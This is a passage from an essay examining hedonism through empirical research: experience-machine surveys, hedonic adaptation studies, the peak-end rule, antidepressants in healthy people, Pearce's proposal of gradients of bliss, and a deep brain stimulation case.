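Nozick asks readers to assume that the machine works perfectly, but many don't. Weijers found that 34 per cent of those who refused gave a reason that conflicted with the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. He attributed another 10 per cent of refusals to an overactive imagination, though some of these people had only said that the machine seemed scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unfair to count a concern about artificiality as a mistake, because Nozick himself gives it as a reason to refuse.

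Leaving out these answers helps hedonism less than it might seem. Discarding the 34 per cent removes about 22 of the 66 refusals and leaves 44 against 13 acceptances, so more than three-quarters of the remaining students still refuse. People may not know their real reasons, and a student who dreads the tank may write down a more respectable objection. But this uncertainty makes it just as risky to explain the refusals as errors.

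Philosophers also have trouble sticking to the terms of the thought experiment. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr put versions of the machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or added to the story, against 39 per cent of the others, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Bramble, for example, argues that the machine could not provide the pleasures of love, because artificial intelligence is too poor at language and facial expression. That was a reasonable remark about the technology of 2016, but Nozick stipulates that the machine can provide them. Bramble also suggests that someone who lost the memory of plugging in might not be the same person afterwards, so that plugging in would be a kind of death, but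 Nozick's question assumes that you survive.

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted an experience machine, while 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill". This may be partly because people find pills less alarming than electrodes. But the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it still sees her real friends and does her real job. A person who cares about reality therefore has much less reason to refuse it. We would expect the increase whether people refused the machine because they distrust strange technology or because they value contact with the world.

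De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But those people know that the world is virtual, and the friends they meet there are real people, so the example does more to show that time spent in virtual worlds can be worthwhile than to refute Nozick.

### Caring about other people

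Someone who trusts the machine and has no attachment to the status quo might still refuse for reasons unrelated to her own good. "I cannot ignore my husband and son," one of Löhr's philosophers wrote, and another worried that his girlfriend would be sad. Weijers's students mentioned their responsibilities. Nozick's story rules out such reasons because others can plug in too, and Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on others, but it is hard to set aside one's family on instruction. Where these worries persist, the refusals show that people care about more than their own well-being, which a hedonist about well-being can readily accept.

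Weijers used two online surveys to test how much other people matter to the choice. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that would give them far more enjoyable lives, including contact with improved copies of everyone they loved. Of these, 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them, compared with the 16 per cent of students who accepted Nozick's original offer. He asked another 101 people the same question, but added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in touch again. Of this group, 68 per cent thought it best to accept.

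Weijers takes this to show that reality matters less than other people do, and that Nozick overrated it. But the result also fits a view Nozick would have welcomed, that real friendship is good for a person in itself. If that view is right, someone in the first survey would lose that good by entering the machine, while someone in the second has already lost it and would lose nothing more. People should then be much more willing to enter in the second case, as they were. The result is evidence against the idea that contact with reality is valuable however lonely it is, but it gives little support to the idea that only pleasure is valuable.

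Weijers (2018) found in *Experience Machine Experiments* that people who were interested in virtual reality, and people who had often felt depressed in the previous week, were more likely to say they should plug in. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, and that neither effect appeared in the survey where family and friends had plugged in. If the link with depression is real, it makes sense, because the machine has more to offer people who enjoy their lives less. That would fit both hedonism and the view that pleasure is one good among several.

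A few hedonists explain all refusals to plug in by pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes every other desire, so that even a preference for reality grew out of the pursuit of enjoyment. His argument depends on psychological hedonism, and the refusals look like evidence against it, since people are turning down what they believe to be the more pleasant life. It is more plausible that pleasure explains some of the refusals. Nozick tells readers to discount the distress of deciding to plug in, but people are often bad at discounting that kind of distress, as when they put off going to the dentist.

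### Two lives that feel the same

Each of these explanations weakens the step from "people would not plug in" to "plugging in would be worse for them". Crisp and Eden Lin avoid that step by comparing two lives instead. Crisp describes a rich and pleasant life that includes a great novel, scientific discoveries and love, and then a life in a machine that feels exactly the same. Hedonism implies that both are equally good for the person living them, but most people think the first is better. Nobody has to choose to plug in, so status quo bias plays no part, and nobody has to give up any pleasure. Kagan's deceived businessman raises the same problem for hedonism.

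Rowland tested a version of this on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the story of Boris so that Boris's life would be equally long and happy whichever option he chose, and so that the machine would never break. Seventy-three people (90 per cent) said that Boris should choose reality for his own sake. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

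Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mistake that severely undermines his study. He had anticipated this objection and asked all 73 participants to explain their choice. Only one said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but people who have just made a choice may invent a reason for it, and Rowland could easily have added a third option.

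The encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. When the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case hedonism is false. That choice therefore doesn't show that they think reality matters much. Nozick's original question had the advantage that people had to give up pleasure to choose reality, and they did. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, add that the real novelist gives the world a novel and the one in the tank doesn't. We may be admiring the real novelist's life for being morally better and then mistaking that for its being better for her.

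The encyclopedia's objection concerns how people ought to choose, but Crisp asks which life is better, a question people can answer directly. Moral admiration can't fully explain their answers either. Even if the real novelist never published and her discoveries came to nothing, many people would still think her friends' love benefited her in a way the copies' behaviour would not have. The hedonist has to reject this judgement. She may be right, but she needs an argument such as Bramble's, because pointing to bias in the surveys isn't enough.

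Together, the experiments fit what Rowland calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". On this view, contact with reality is good for a person in itself, but a lot of pleasure outside reality can be better for her than a little within it. This explains why 87 per cent of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison, why a small majority favoured the machine when it gave Boris better times, and why almost everyone chose reality for him when he lost nothing by it. Other explanations are possible, and most of the participants were students or online volunteers answering questions about science fiction. But if the view is correct, hedonism is false and the machine could still be best for someone whose real life is bad enough.

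### The tank and the electrode

Philosophers often discuss the electrode and the tank together because both provide pleasure without its usual causes, but people object to them for different reasons. Someone on the electrode need not be deceived, since she may know what is happening to her. People are repelled by how little her life contains, because she has one sensation and nothing to think about or do. The person in the tank has a full and varied life as far as she can tell, with friends and hard problems to solve, and people object that almost everything she believes about it is false.

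Kimberley Inglis's 2021 study is part of the literature on Nozick's experience machine, but its scenario is closer to brain electrodes than to Nozick's tank. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives it a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this would be a good future that we should want to bring about. That is a stronger rejection than any version of the tank has received, but Inglis asked what kind of future is good, which is partly a moral question. Her participants may have thought that universal bliss would be good for everyone and still be a poor future for the world. They may also have imagined getting bored, which the machine rules out.

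A quantitative hedonist has no objection in principle to either device and should prefer whichever gives more total pleasure. Someone who follows Mill can object to the electrode, since it seems to use none of the higher faculties. The tank is harder for him to object to, because its occupant feels as if she is reasoning, imagining and loving. If he says that only real thinking counts, he is relying on a difference that she can't feel. An attitude theorist has no objection to the tank, since the people in it want their experiences very much.

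The chatbot's false praise is more like the tank, though the rejected writer still has a real life, with one false belief in it. Someone who thinks that reality is good in itself can say that this belief alone makes her worse off, even if it never reduces her pleasure.

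## Adaptation and the measurement of happiness, from 1971

Ordinary pleasures wear off, unlike those of Smart's electrode and Nozick's tank, which last as long as the thought experiments require. A writer whose story is accepted may be delighted for a week but feel little about it by the summer. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return towards their earlier level after a change for better or worse. If the value of a pleasure depends partly on how long it lasts, as Bentham thought, many of the things people work for may do them much less good than they expect.

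### The treadmill

The American psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the strongest version of the idea in 1971. They thought that emotions adapt much as the sense of smell does when someone walks into a bakery and soon stops noticing the bread. On their view, people react to a change in their lives, get used to it and return to a neutral state, so pursuing happiness is like walking on a treadmill. Diener, Lucas and Scollon point out in their 2006 review, *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, that this implies a sick beggar with no friends would be as happy as a healthy billionaire with many.

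A model with invented numbers shows how the treadmill works. Suppose a woman's pleasure in any year is the gap between her circumstances and the level she is used to, and she gets used to half of the gap each year. If her circumstances improve by 10 points and stay there, she gets 10 points of pleasure in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total never reaches 20. To get 10 points every year, she needs a further improvement of 5 points each year. If she loses the original improvement after getting used to it, the pain over the following years cancels the pleasure. In this model, her lifetime total depends only on how far the level she is used to has risen by the end of her life.

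Brickman and Campbell thought the only way to become permanently happier might be to step off the hedonic treadmill, as Epicurus and the Stoics had advised people to do by wanting less.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence came seven years later. For *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman questioned 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not, and 29 people paralysed in recent accidents. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and also how much they enjoyed everyday things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke. The average ratings were:

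| Group | Happiness now | Enjoyment of everyday things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery winners (22) | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours and enjoyed everyday things less. The researchers reasoned that a fortune would please people less than they expect, because winners get used to what it buys and everyday pleasures such as breakfast seem dull after the thrill of winning.

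The accident victims were less happy than the controls, although in popular retellings they were as happy as the lottery winners. Diener and colleagues calculated that the gap between the victims and the controls was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. People were surprised that the victims rated themselves above the middle of the scale, but their surprise shows only that they had expected worse.

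The result for the winners is weak for a different reason, which is the small sample. If their ratings varied about as much as everyone else's, comparing 22 winners with 22 other people can't show whether winners are half a point less happy than their neighbours or almost a point happier. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win or the accident. People who break their backs may have been unusually active and cheerful beforehand, in which case they lost more than the table suggests. A much larger study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), compared Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain did not appear to fade over time, although the effect on their reported happiness was significantly smaller.

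### Which changes fade

To see adaptation, researchers need to question the same people before and after an event. The German Socio-Economic Panel has done this since 1984 by asking thousands of people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues used the panel's first 15 years of data to compare each person's answers after a wedding or a bereavement with the same person's answers from at least two years before it.

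The effect of marriage was much as Brickman and Campbell would have predicted. The 1,761 people who married and stayed married were about 0.23 points more satisfied around the time of the wedding, but returned to their earlier level after roughly five years. They had also been more satisfied than average long before they married, which partly explains why married people seem happier in one-time surveys.

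People varied widely around this average, though. About as many were less satisfied after marrying as were more satisfied. Someone who began at the 45th percentile of the population and gained one standard deviation more than average would have risen to the 75th, while someone who gained one standard deviation less than average would have fallen to the 23rd. People's initial reaction to marriage predicted most of the difference. Those who had been less satisfied beforehand gained more, perhaps because they had been lonelier.

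The 513 widows and widowers in the study lost 0.86 points around the time of the death. They recovered slowly and came closest to their old level after eight years, when they were still 0.15 points below it. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, a 2008 analysis of twenty years of the same panel by Clark, Diener and colleagues, found a faster recovery, with most of the loss gone after two years. It used a different statistical model, which also allowed for changes in income and health, so the estimated speed of recovery seems to depend partly on the method. It also found full adaptation to divorce, whereas Lucas had found a lasting loss.

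Both groups found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction for a long time. In the analysis by Clark and colleagues, a man's satisfaction was 0.76 points lower in his first year of unemployment than when he was outside the labour force, and 0.85 points lower in his fifth. The differences for women were smaller and less certain, but also showed little sign of quick recovery. Lucas and his co-workers reported in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) that people's satisfaction on average stayed below its former level even after they were working again.

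Severe disability has the largest lasting effect in these studies. Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Among those officially certified as completely disabled, happiness dropped by 1.2 standard deviations and hardly recovered.

So the treadmill describes adaptation to marriage fairly well, but not adaptation to disability. Diener and colleagues also reject the idea that people return to a neutral state. About three-quarters of the groups they reviewed reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion, and people differ in their usual level, partly for genetic reasons. That level can also change. Over 17 years, 24 per cent of the Germans in one sample moved significantly away from their starting level.

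### Measuring satisfaction and measuring feelings

These panel results all concern satisfaction with life, whereas a hedonist cares about pleasure. A woman can be satisfied with a life of hard and often miserable work because she is proud of it, or dissatisfied with an easy life that she mostly enjoys. People answering satisfaction questions evaluate their lives. They do the same on the Cantril ladder, where they place themselves on one of eleven steps between the worst and the best possible life for them. They make these judgements in a few seconds, which is too little time to add up a year's pleasures.

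Experience sampling measures momentary affect, meaning how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. A pager or phone signals at random times through the day, and the person records what she is doing and how she feels. This relies very little on memory, but the signals are a nuisance, and people are likely to ignore them at some of the best and worst moments of their lives.

Day reconstruction is a cheaper alternative to experience sampling. Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced it in 2004 in a study of 909 employed women in Texas. Each woman divided the previous day into episodes and noted when each began and ended, what she was doing and who was there. She then rated how strongly she had felt each of several emotions during the episode, such as happiness, worry and frustration, from 0 to 6. An episode's net affect is its average positive rating minus its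 average negative rating, and the day's net affect is the average across episodes, weighted by their length. The women felt best during sex and worst while commuting, and they enjoyed watching television more than looking after their children.

With these scores, one person's 4 may be another's 6, a problem Edgeworth never solved. Kahneman and Krueger later suggested avoiding it with the U-index, the share of a person's time in which her strongest feeling is negative. The index depends only on which of her own feelings was strongest, so it doesn't matter how she uses the numbers. But it counts an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of agony, so no hedonist can accept it as a measure of well-being.

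Whether the harm of unemployment seems to last depends partly on how well-being is measured. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* uses an American survey that asked people both to rate their lives on a ladder and to report their feelings. Men who had lost a job one or two years earlier placed themselves about half a step lower on the ladder than other men, but their net affect was no lower. Women who had lost a job did feel worse, with more pain, sadness and stress, though the difference shrank with time. The survey compares different people at one time, so this is only indirect evidence of adaptation. In a 2010 German study, Andreas Knabe and three colleagues used day reconstruction and found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people and felt worse when doing the same things. But the two groups had about the same average affect over the whole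 day, because the unemployed spent more of their time on things people enjoy. A hedonist who read only the panel studies would think that unemployment does lasting harm to well-being, but this evidence should make her much less sure.

People's answers may also adapt differently from their feelings. A man in a wheelchair who rates his life at 7 may have recovered his old cheerfulness, or he may now mean "7 for someone in my position". He may also have stopped noticing something that still makes his days worse. On a hedonist view, only the first of these restores his well-being, and we can't tell from a satisfaction score which of the three has happened.

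### Experienced utility

Bentham would have judged an experience by adding up the pleasure and pain of each moment. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin worked out when such a sum makes sense. The paper distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. Economists had come to use "utility" in the first sense, but Bentham had meant the second.

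They imposed three conditions on the value of an experience. Adding a stretch of neutral time leaves it unchanged. Raising the pleasantness of any moment never lowers it. Replacing one part of the experience with a better part always raises it. They proved that if these conditions hold, experiences rank by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the person's rating at time t, and v converts ratings into numbers that one can add. To find v, someone has to compare durations. If one minute of pain at level 7 is as bad as two minutes at level 6, then v(7) is twice v(6). The formula is Edgeworth's area under the curve, with these comparisons in place of his smallest noticeable step.

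The third condition matters most because it makes each part count separately. A long enough stretch of faint pleasure therefore outweighs any life, as in Crisp's story of the oyster. The condition also means the order of moments has no importance of its own. If a holiday ends badly, the formula counts the low ratings at the end but adds no further penalty for the bad ending.

### What colonoscopy patients remembered

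In 1996 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported on 154 patients who rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length made almost no difference to how much total pain the patients later said they had felt. The best predictor of these judgements was the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

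Two of the patients each gave 8 as their worst pain rating. One had an 8-minute procedure that ended at a rating of 7, so the rule gives 7.5. The other had a 24-minute procedure that ended at 1, so the rule gives 4.5. The second patient remembered less pain despite going through far more.

Memories of this kind also affect choices. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

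Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman then tested this on 682 colonoscopy patients in a randomised trial published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and the unpleasantness of the whole procedure at 4.4, against 4.9. In the following years, their odds of returning for another colonoscopy were about 1.4 times as high. These differences are small, and the one in return visits only just reached statistical significance. The peak-end rule is also less reliable for longer experiences. Simon Kemp and colleagues found in 2008 that it was not an especially good guide to how students remembered their holidays.

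By Bentham's measure, the doctors made the procedure itself worse, because they added discomfort and removed none. A hedonist can still approve if the better memory spares the patient some dread, or if she comes back and the next examination catches a cancer in time, because later pleasures and pains also count. But if she never thinks about the procedure again and never needs another, the extra minutes only harmed her, even though she would say, if asked, that hers was the better treatment.

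A hedonist has to count the pleasure that was felt rather than the pleasure remembered, because a memory that nobody recalls is not an experience. Kahneman took this view in the 1990s, but by 2011, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he had decided that a theory of well-being must count both what people feel and what they want, including the memories they want. His later view is a rival to hedonism. The difference between felt and remembered pleasure matters for the chatbot too, because a user who rates a conversation when it ends may score a dull evening with a charming last ten minutes above a pleasant one that becomes dull at the end.

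### Raising the total in spite of adaptation

Someone who wants to increase a person's total pleasure can respond to adaptation in a few ways, the crudest of which is to keep increasing the stimulus. In the model, the stimulus must rise by a further 5 points every year just to keep pleasure constant. This takes ever more resources, and stopping hurts. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the related conclusion that chatbots trained to give momentary boosts may bring no lasting gain. They rely on the review by Diener and colleagues, which is mostly about single events such as weddings, so it is weaker evidence about a small pleasure repeated every day.

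Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found in *Interrupted Consumption* (2008) that people enjoyed a massage more when it had a break in the middle, though most would have chosen not to have one. People get used to a massage as it goes on, and a break undoes this. Breaks made an annoying noise worse for the same reason, which suggests that it is better to space out pleasures and get pains over in one go.

A third approach is to look for changes that people don't get used to. The panel studies suggest that preventing disability does more lasting good than helping people marry, and that company helps lonely people most. Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler thought that a condition keeps affecting people for as long as it draws their attention, but nobody had tested this rigorously when Diener and colleagues wrote their review. The review also describes exercises that raised people's happiness for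 six months or more. This approach best fits ordinary ideas of helping someone, but its gains are limited to effects that last, and most of the lasting effects in the panel studies are losses to avoid.

The last way is to change the capacity to adapt, or the level to which people return. People can already do some of this, since those who learn to see a setback differently tend to feel better after it. But identical twins raised apart resemble each other in well-being much more than fraternal twins raised apart, which suggests that biology has a large influence and that a drug or device might alter it. If the woman in the model got used to only a tenth of the gap each year, the same improvement would bring her up to 100 points of pleasure instead of 20. She would still need to adapt to losses as fast as before, or they would hurt for longer too. Adaptation is also useful because it lets constant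 things fade so that people can attend to new ones. A woman who was still as thrilled by her first acceptance letter ten years later might find it hard to concentrate on new writing.

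## Mood drugs and the happiness pill, from 1993

If biology helps to set the level to which people's moods return, a drug might raise that level and keep it raised. Aldous Huxley imagined something like this in the novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which citizens of a future state take soma, a drug that makes them content with shallow and servile lives. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised US President George W. Bush, compared soma to cocaine without the side effects or addiction. The Council thought the worst thing about soma was that its users could no longer want anything better.

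The American psychiatrist Peter Kramer's 1993 book *Listening to Prozac* turned this fear into a practical question. Prozac is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), an antidepressant that slows brain cells' reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger, leaving more of it between the cells. Kramer noticed that some patients felt "better than well" on it, and he called using such drugs to improve a normal personality "cosmetic psychopharmacology".

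One of Kramer's patients, Sally, was a shy woman of 41 who had been sexually abused as a child, had worked in the same job for eighteen years and had no close friends. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, dated several men and married one of them. When her doctor suggested stopping the drug for a while, she refused. Kramer concluded that Prozac had given her the feelings of someone with different genes and a kinder childhood. Many psychiatrists replied that Sally had been chronically depressed and that the drug had simply treated the depression. Kramer answered that doctors must then either widen the definition of mental illness or admit that they are medicating personality.

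### What antidepressants do in healthy people

Sally was desperate when she came for treatment, so her story can't show what Prozac would do for someone in good spirits. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) tested another SSRI on people who weren't ill. They gave 32 volunteers 20 milligrams of escitalopram a day, a normal dose for patients, and gave 34 others a placebo. The volunteers took the capsules for 26 days on average, without knowing which kind they had.

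The questionnaires covered depressive symptoms, anxiety and personality, among other things, but the only significant difference was that people on the drug had more trouble reaching orgasm. At the end, only 53 per cent of the escitalopram group correctly guessed what they had been taking, whereas a happiness pill should be easier to recognise. The questionnaires may have missed an effect, though, because a scale of depressive symptoms has little room to record a healthy person becoming happier.

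The drug did affect how people learned. In one task, volunteers had to work out by trial and error which choice was usually rewarded, and the better choice changed partway through. Those on escitalopram made about as many mistakes as the others, but according to a mathematical model of their choices, wins and losses had less influence on what they did next. In a separate task, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. Langley and colleagues suggested that this lower sensitivity might be related to the emotional flatness that many patients report.

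Other studies have found small effects. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (2020), a trial with 64 healthy volunteers, concluded that SSRIs make people process rewards with a more positive bias, which may improve their mood later. In *Behavioral, cortical and autonomic effects of single-dose escitalopram on the induction*, a single 10-milligram dose weakened people's feelings of fear by about 12 per cent and of disgust by about 11 per cent, while a placebo had no significant effect. One dose is a poor guide to months of use, though, and Serretti, Calati and colleagues noted differences between acute and longer use in *Antidepressants in healthy subjects*, a review of research on volunteers. *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?* (2006), an essay sceptical of the usual account of these drugs, states that they don't appear to elevate mood in healthy people.

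Users and their doctors are more enthusiastic. According to the Council, people who take SSRIs without a definite illness commonly report that sadness and anger diminish, that rejection hurts less and for less time, and that their confidence grows. None describes anything close to perpetual bliss. The trials are small and last only a few weeks, so these reports may be accurate for some people. But people who expect a drug to help often feel better for that reason alone, which is why the trials use placebos.

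The real drugs fall far short of soma. SSRIs take weeks to work and mainly weaken bad feelings. Ecstasy (MDMA), which also makes more serotonin available, produces bliss, but it soon wears off. About half the participants in Hindriks and Douven's study accepted an "experience pill", but no such drug existed.

### Emotional blunting

Many patients say that antidepressants flatten their good feelings as well as their bad ones, which doctors call emotional blunting. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* describes people who become indifferent to events and family members that should matter to them, and cites a study of 316 patients in which 35 per cent had stopped treatment because of blunting. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a recent review, reports that estimates usually range from 40 to just over 60 per cent of patients. One survey of 1,829 users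 found blunting in about 60 per cent, and a later international survey of 953 people found it in 71 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how often the drugs are to blame. People with a complaint are more likely to answer a survey about side effects, according to the review, and most of the data come from surveys taken at a single time. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, treat blunting as a common symptom among people with depression, so some patients on antidepressants would have felt flat without them. Two of the three researchers worked for Lundbeck, which sells antidepressants, but depression was known to dull pleasure long before SSRIs existed. The results from Langley's healthy volunteers suggest that the drug itself has some flattening effect, though choices in a laboratory game are very different from indifference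 to one's children.

A hedonist can object to emotional blunting without adding a new principle, because it takes away pleasure. Whether it makes a particular life worse depends on how much pain it also takes away. A drug that raised people's mood and left their pleasures intact would pose a harder question for her.

### Three complaints about a happiness pill

The Council's main worry was that such a drug would separate feelings from the deeds and events that warrant them. It gave the example of a young man on Ecstasy who tells a woman at a party that he loves her and wants to marry her. He means it, but the Council called his feelings "neither true nor truly his". It meant that his love does not fit the facts, because he hardly knows her, and is not his own, because the drug produced it. The Council also objected that the drug would remove a useful warning, since sorrow and discontent teach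 people and push them to improve.

Each of these objections can apply without the others, though critics of mood drugs often treat them as one. A man who was born cheerful may feel almost nothing when his mother dies. His calm is his own, but it doesn't fit what has happened. Sally's gladness fits her real marriage and promotion, so the only doubt is whether it is hers. A runner who takes a painkiller before a race may run on a broken ankle, though nobody would call her comfort false or inauthentic.

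To explain what a fitting feeling is, the Council used St Augustine's account of his grief at his mother's death. He held back his tears and was ashamed of his sadness, but the Council thought sadness was the humanly appropriate response. It said that a drug that eased grief might lead mourners to give the dead person "less significance than he or she deserves". A hedonist about well-being can accept this, because it is a claim about what the living owe the dead. She can say that a cheerful mourner fails his mother but deny that his cheerfulness is bad for him. Similarly, an essay in The New Atlantis complained that people now use psychotherapy "to feel good without having to be good", which is a complaint about their virtue. To refute hedonism, the Council would have to show that an unfitting pleasure is worth less to the person who feels it. For this, it relied mostly on the claim that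 nobody wants the pleasure of playing baseball without playing baseball. People's answers to questions about Nozick's machine suggest that this is too strong, although most people do place some value on the real thing.

Judging whether a feeling is fitting also requires a standard. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) points out that people of average temperament think habitual optimists see the world as better than it is, while the optimists find everyone else needlessly gloomy, and people with chronic depression may think both groups deluded. The Council tends to treat the ordinary reaction as the correct one, but if people had evolved to be a little more cheerful, the ordinary reaction would be different. This makes it hard to say exactly how sad a rejected writer ought to be. Some reactions are still less fitting than others, since almost anyone would agree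 that delight at a friend's death is a mistake.

The complaint that drug-induced happiness is not one's own has weaker support, and the Council itself partly withdrew it. It said it would be wrong to claim that people on Prozac don't really love the spouses they met while taking it. It also said that Prozac only enabled Sally to do the things that made her happy. Sally thought the drug had let her true personality emerge. Kramer's description of her suggests another reply. Nobody chooses her genes or her childhood, so it is odd to say that a cheerful temperament belongs to a woman who inherited it but not to one who chose it.

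The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that changes in personality are authentic if the person knows how they came about and identifies with them. This handles Sally well, but a strong enough drug could make people approve of anything, including the drug. Some ethicists therefore ask whether the person approved beforehand. Someone who begs for help and is still grateful for it years later passes both tests, whereas the young man at the party would probably take back his proposal the next morning. A hedonist can count the distress of feeling inauthentic as a harm, but not inauthenticity itself. *Losing Meaning* (2021) mentions patients who felt "like a robot" after surgeons implanted electrodes in their brains, although researchers dispute how often this happens and whether the stimulation causes it.

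A hedonist has to take the complaint about warnings most seriously, because ignoring a warning leads to pain later. There is a little evidence that SSRIs make people less responsive to warnings. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), a trial with 64 healthy volunteers, escitalopram reduced learning from punishment. The trial's design is so close to that of Langley and colleagues that many of the volunteers may be the same people, yet Langley and colleagues found no difference in their model in how fast people learned from punishment. Even if the effect is real, it could benefit someone who dwells on every failure.

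### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed removing suffering while keeping the warnings it provides. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he called for the abolition of suffering in all sentient life. He still held this view in a 2025 interview on his website, HedWeb, and argued that changes to the genome could replace the biology of suffering with a "more civilized signalling system". According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he rejects "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss". He wants people to feel intelligent bliss that rises and falls with events, so that it still carries information about those events.

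A simple model shows how his plan differs from soma. Suppose a person's mood is

m = a + b × x,

where x is how good or bad an event is for her aims, a is her usual mood, and b is how strongly she reacts. The numbers below are invented. A rejection letter counts as −4 and an acceptance as +4.

| | a | b | Mood after rejection | Mood after acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 0 | 1 | −4 | 4 |
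| Emotional blunting | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| Soma | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pearce's plan | 10 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

Blunting halves the writer's reactions. If magazines accept half her stories, her average mood stays the same. If they reject nine in ten, it rises from −3.2 to −1.6. Soma gives her the same mood whether she is accepted or rejected, which leaves her no reason to revise. Under Pearce's plan, a rejection still feels 8 points worse than an acceptance, so she has something to gain by revising.

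With equal numbers of each letter, soma and Pearce's plan both average 10, so a quantitative hedonist prefers Pearce's plan only because a person who responds to events will probably do better in the future and help others more. If machines took care of everything, the hedonist would have no reason to prefer it.

Pearce's plan assumes that a fall from 14 to 6 motivates people as well as a fall from 4 to −4 does. Nobody has tested this. Habitually cheerful people seem to manage their lives, which is some evidence for it, but they still feel pain when they touch a hot stove. It is even less clear that his plan satisfies the Council, which wanted people to respond to sad events with "sadness". Pearce's mourner would only feel less joy. That would satisfy the Council if a fitting response only requires worse news to feel worse, but not if some events call for actual suffering. In that case, the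 Council would have to explain why the suffering is good for the mourner.

### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

A doctor in Tübingen, Germany, faced the question in practice. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses from a battery under the skin to electrodes in the brain. Surgeons use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and more experimentally for psychiatric illness. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses one case. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells it.

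The patient was a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When his battery needed changing, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10 at each.

| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
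| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to raise the voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to vary, so that they can experience good events as good. The man gave in and went home, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

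Synofzik and his colleagues defended the refusal by arguing that doctors need not go beyond the therapeutic level just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't set their own heart pacemakers. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right about how the man felt at 4 volts, but the ratings came from a single session, so neither he nor anyone else was an expert on how he would feel after six months at that setting.

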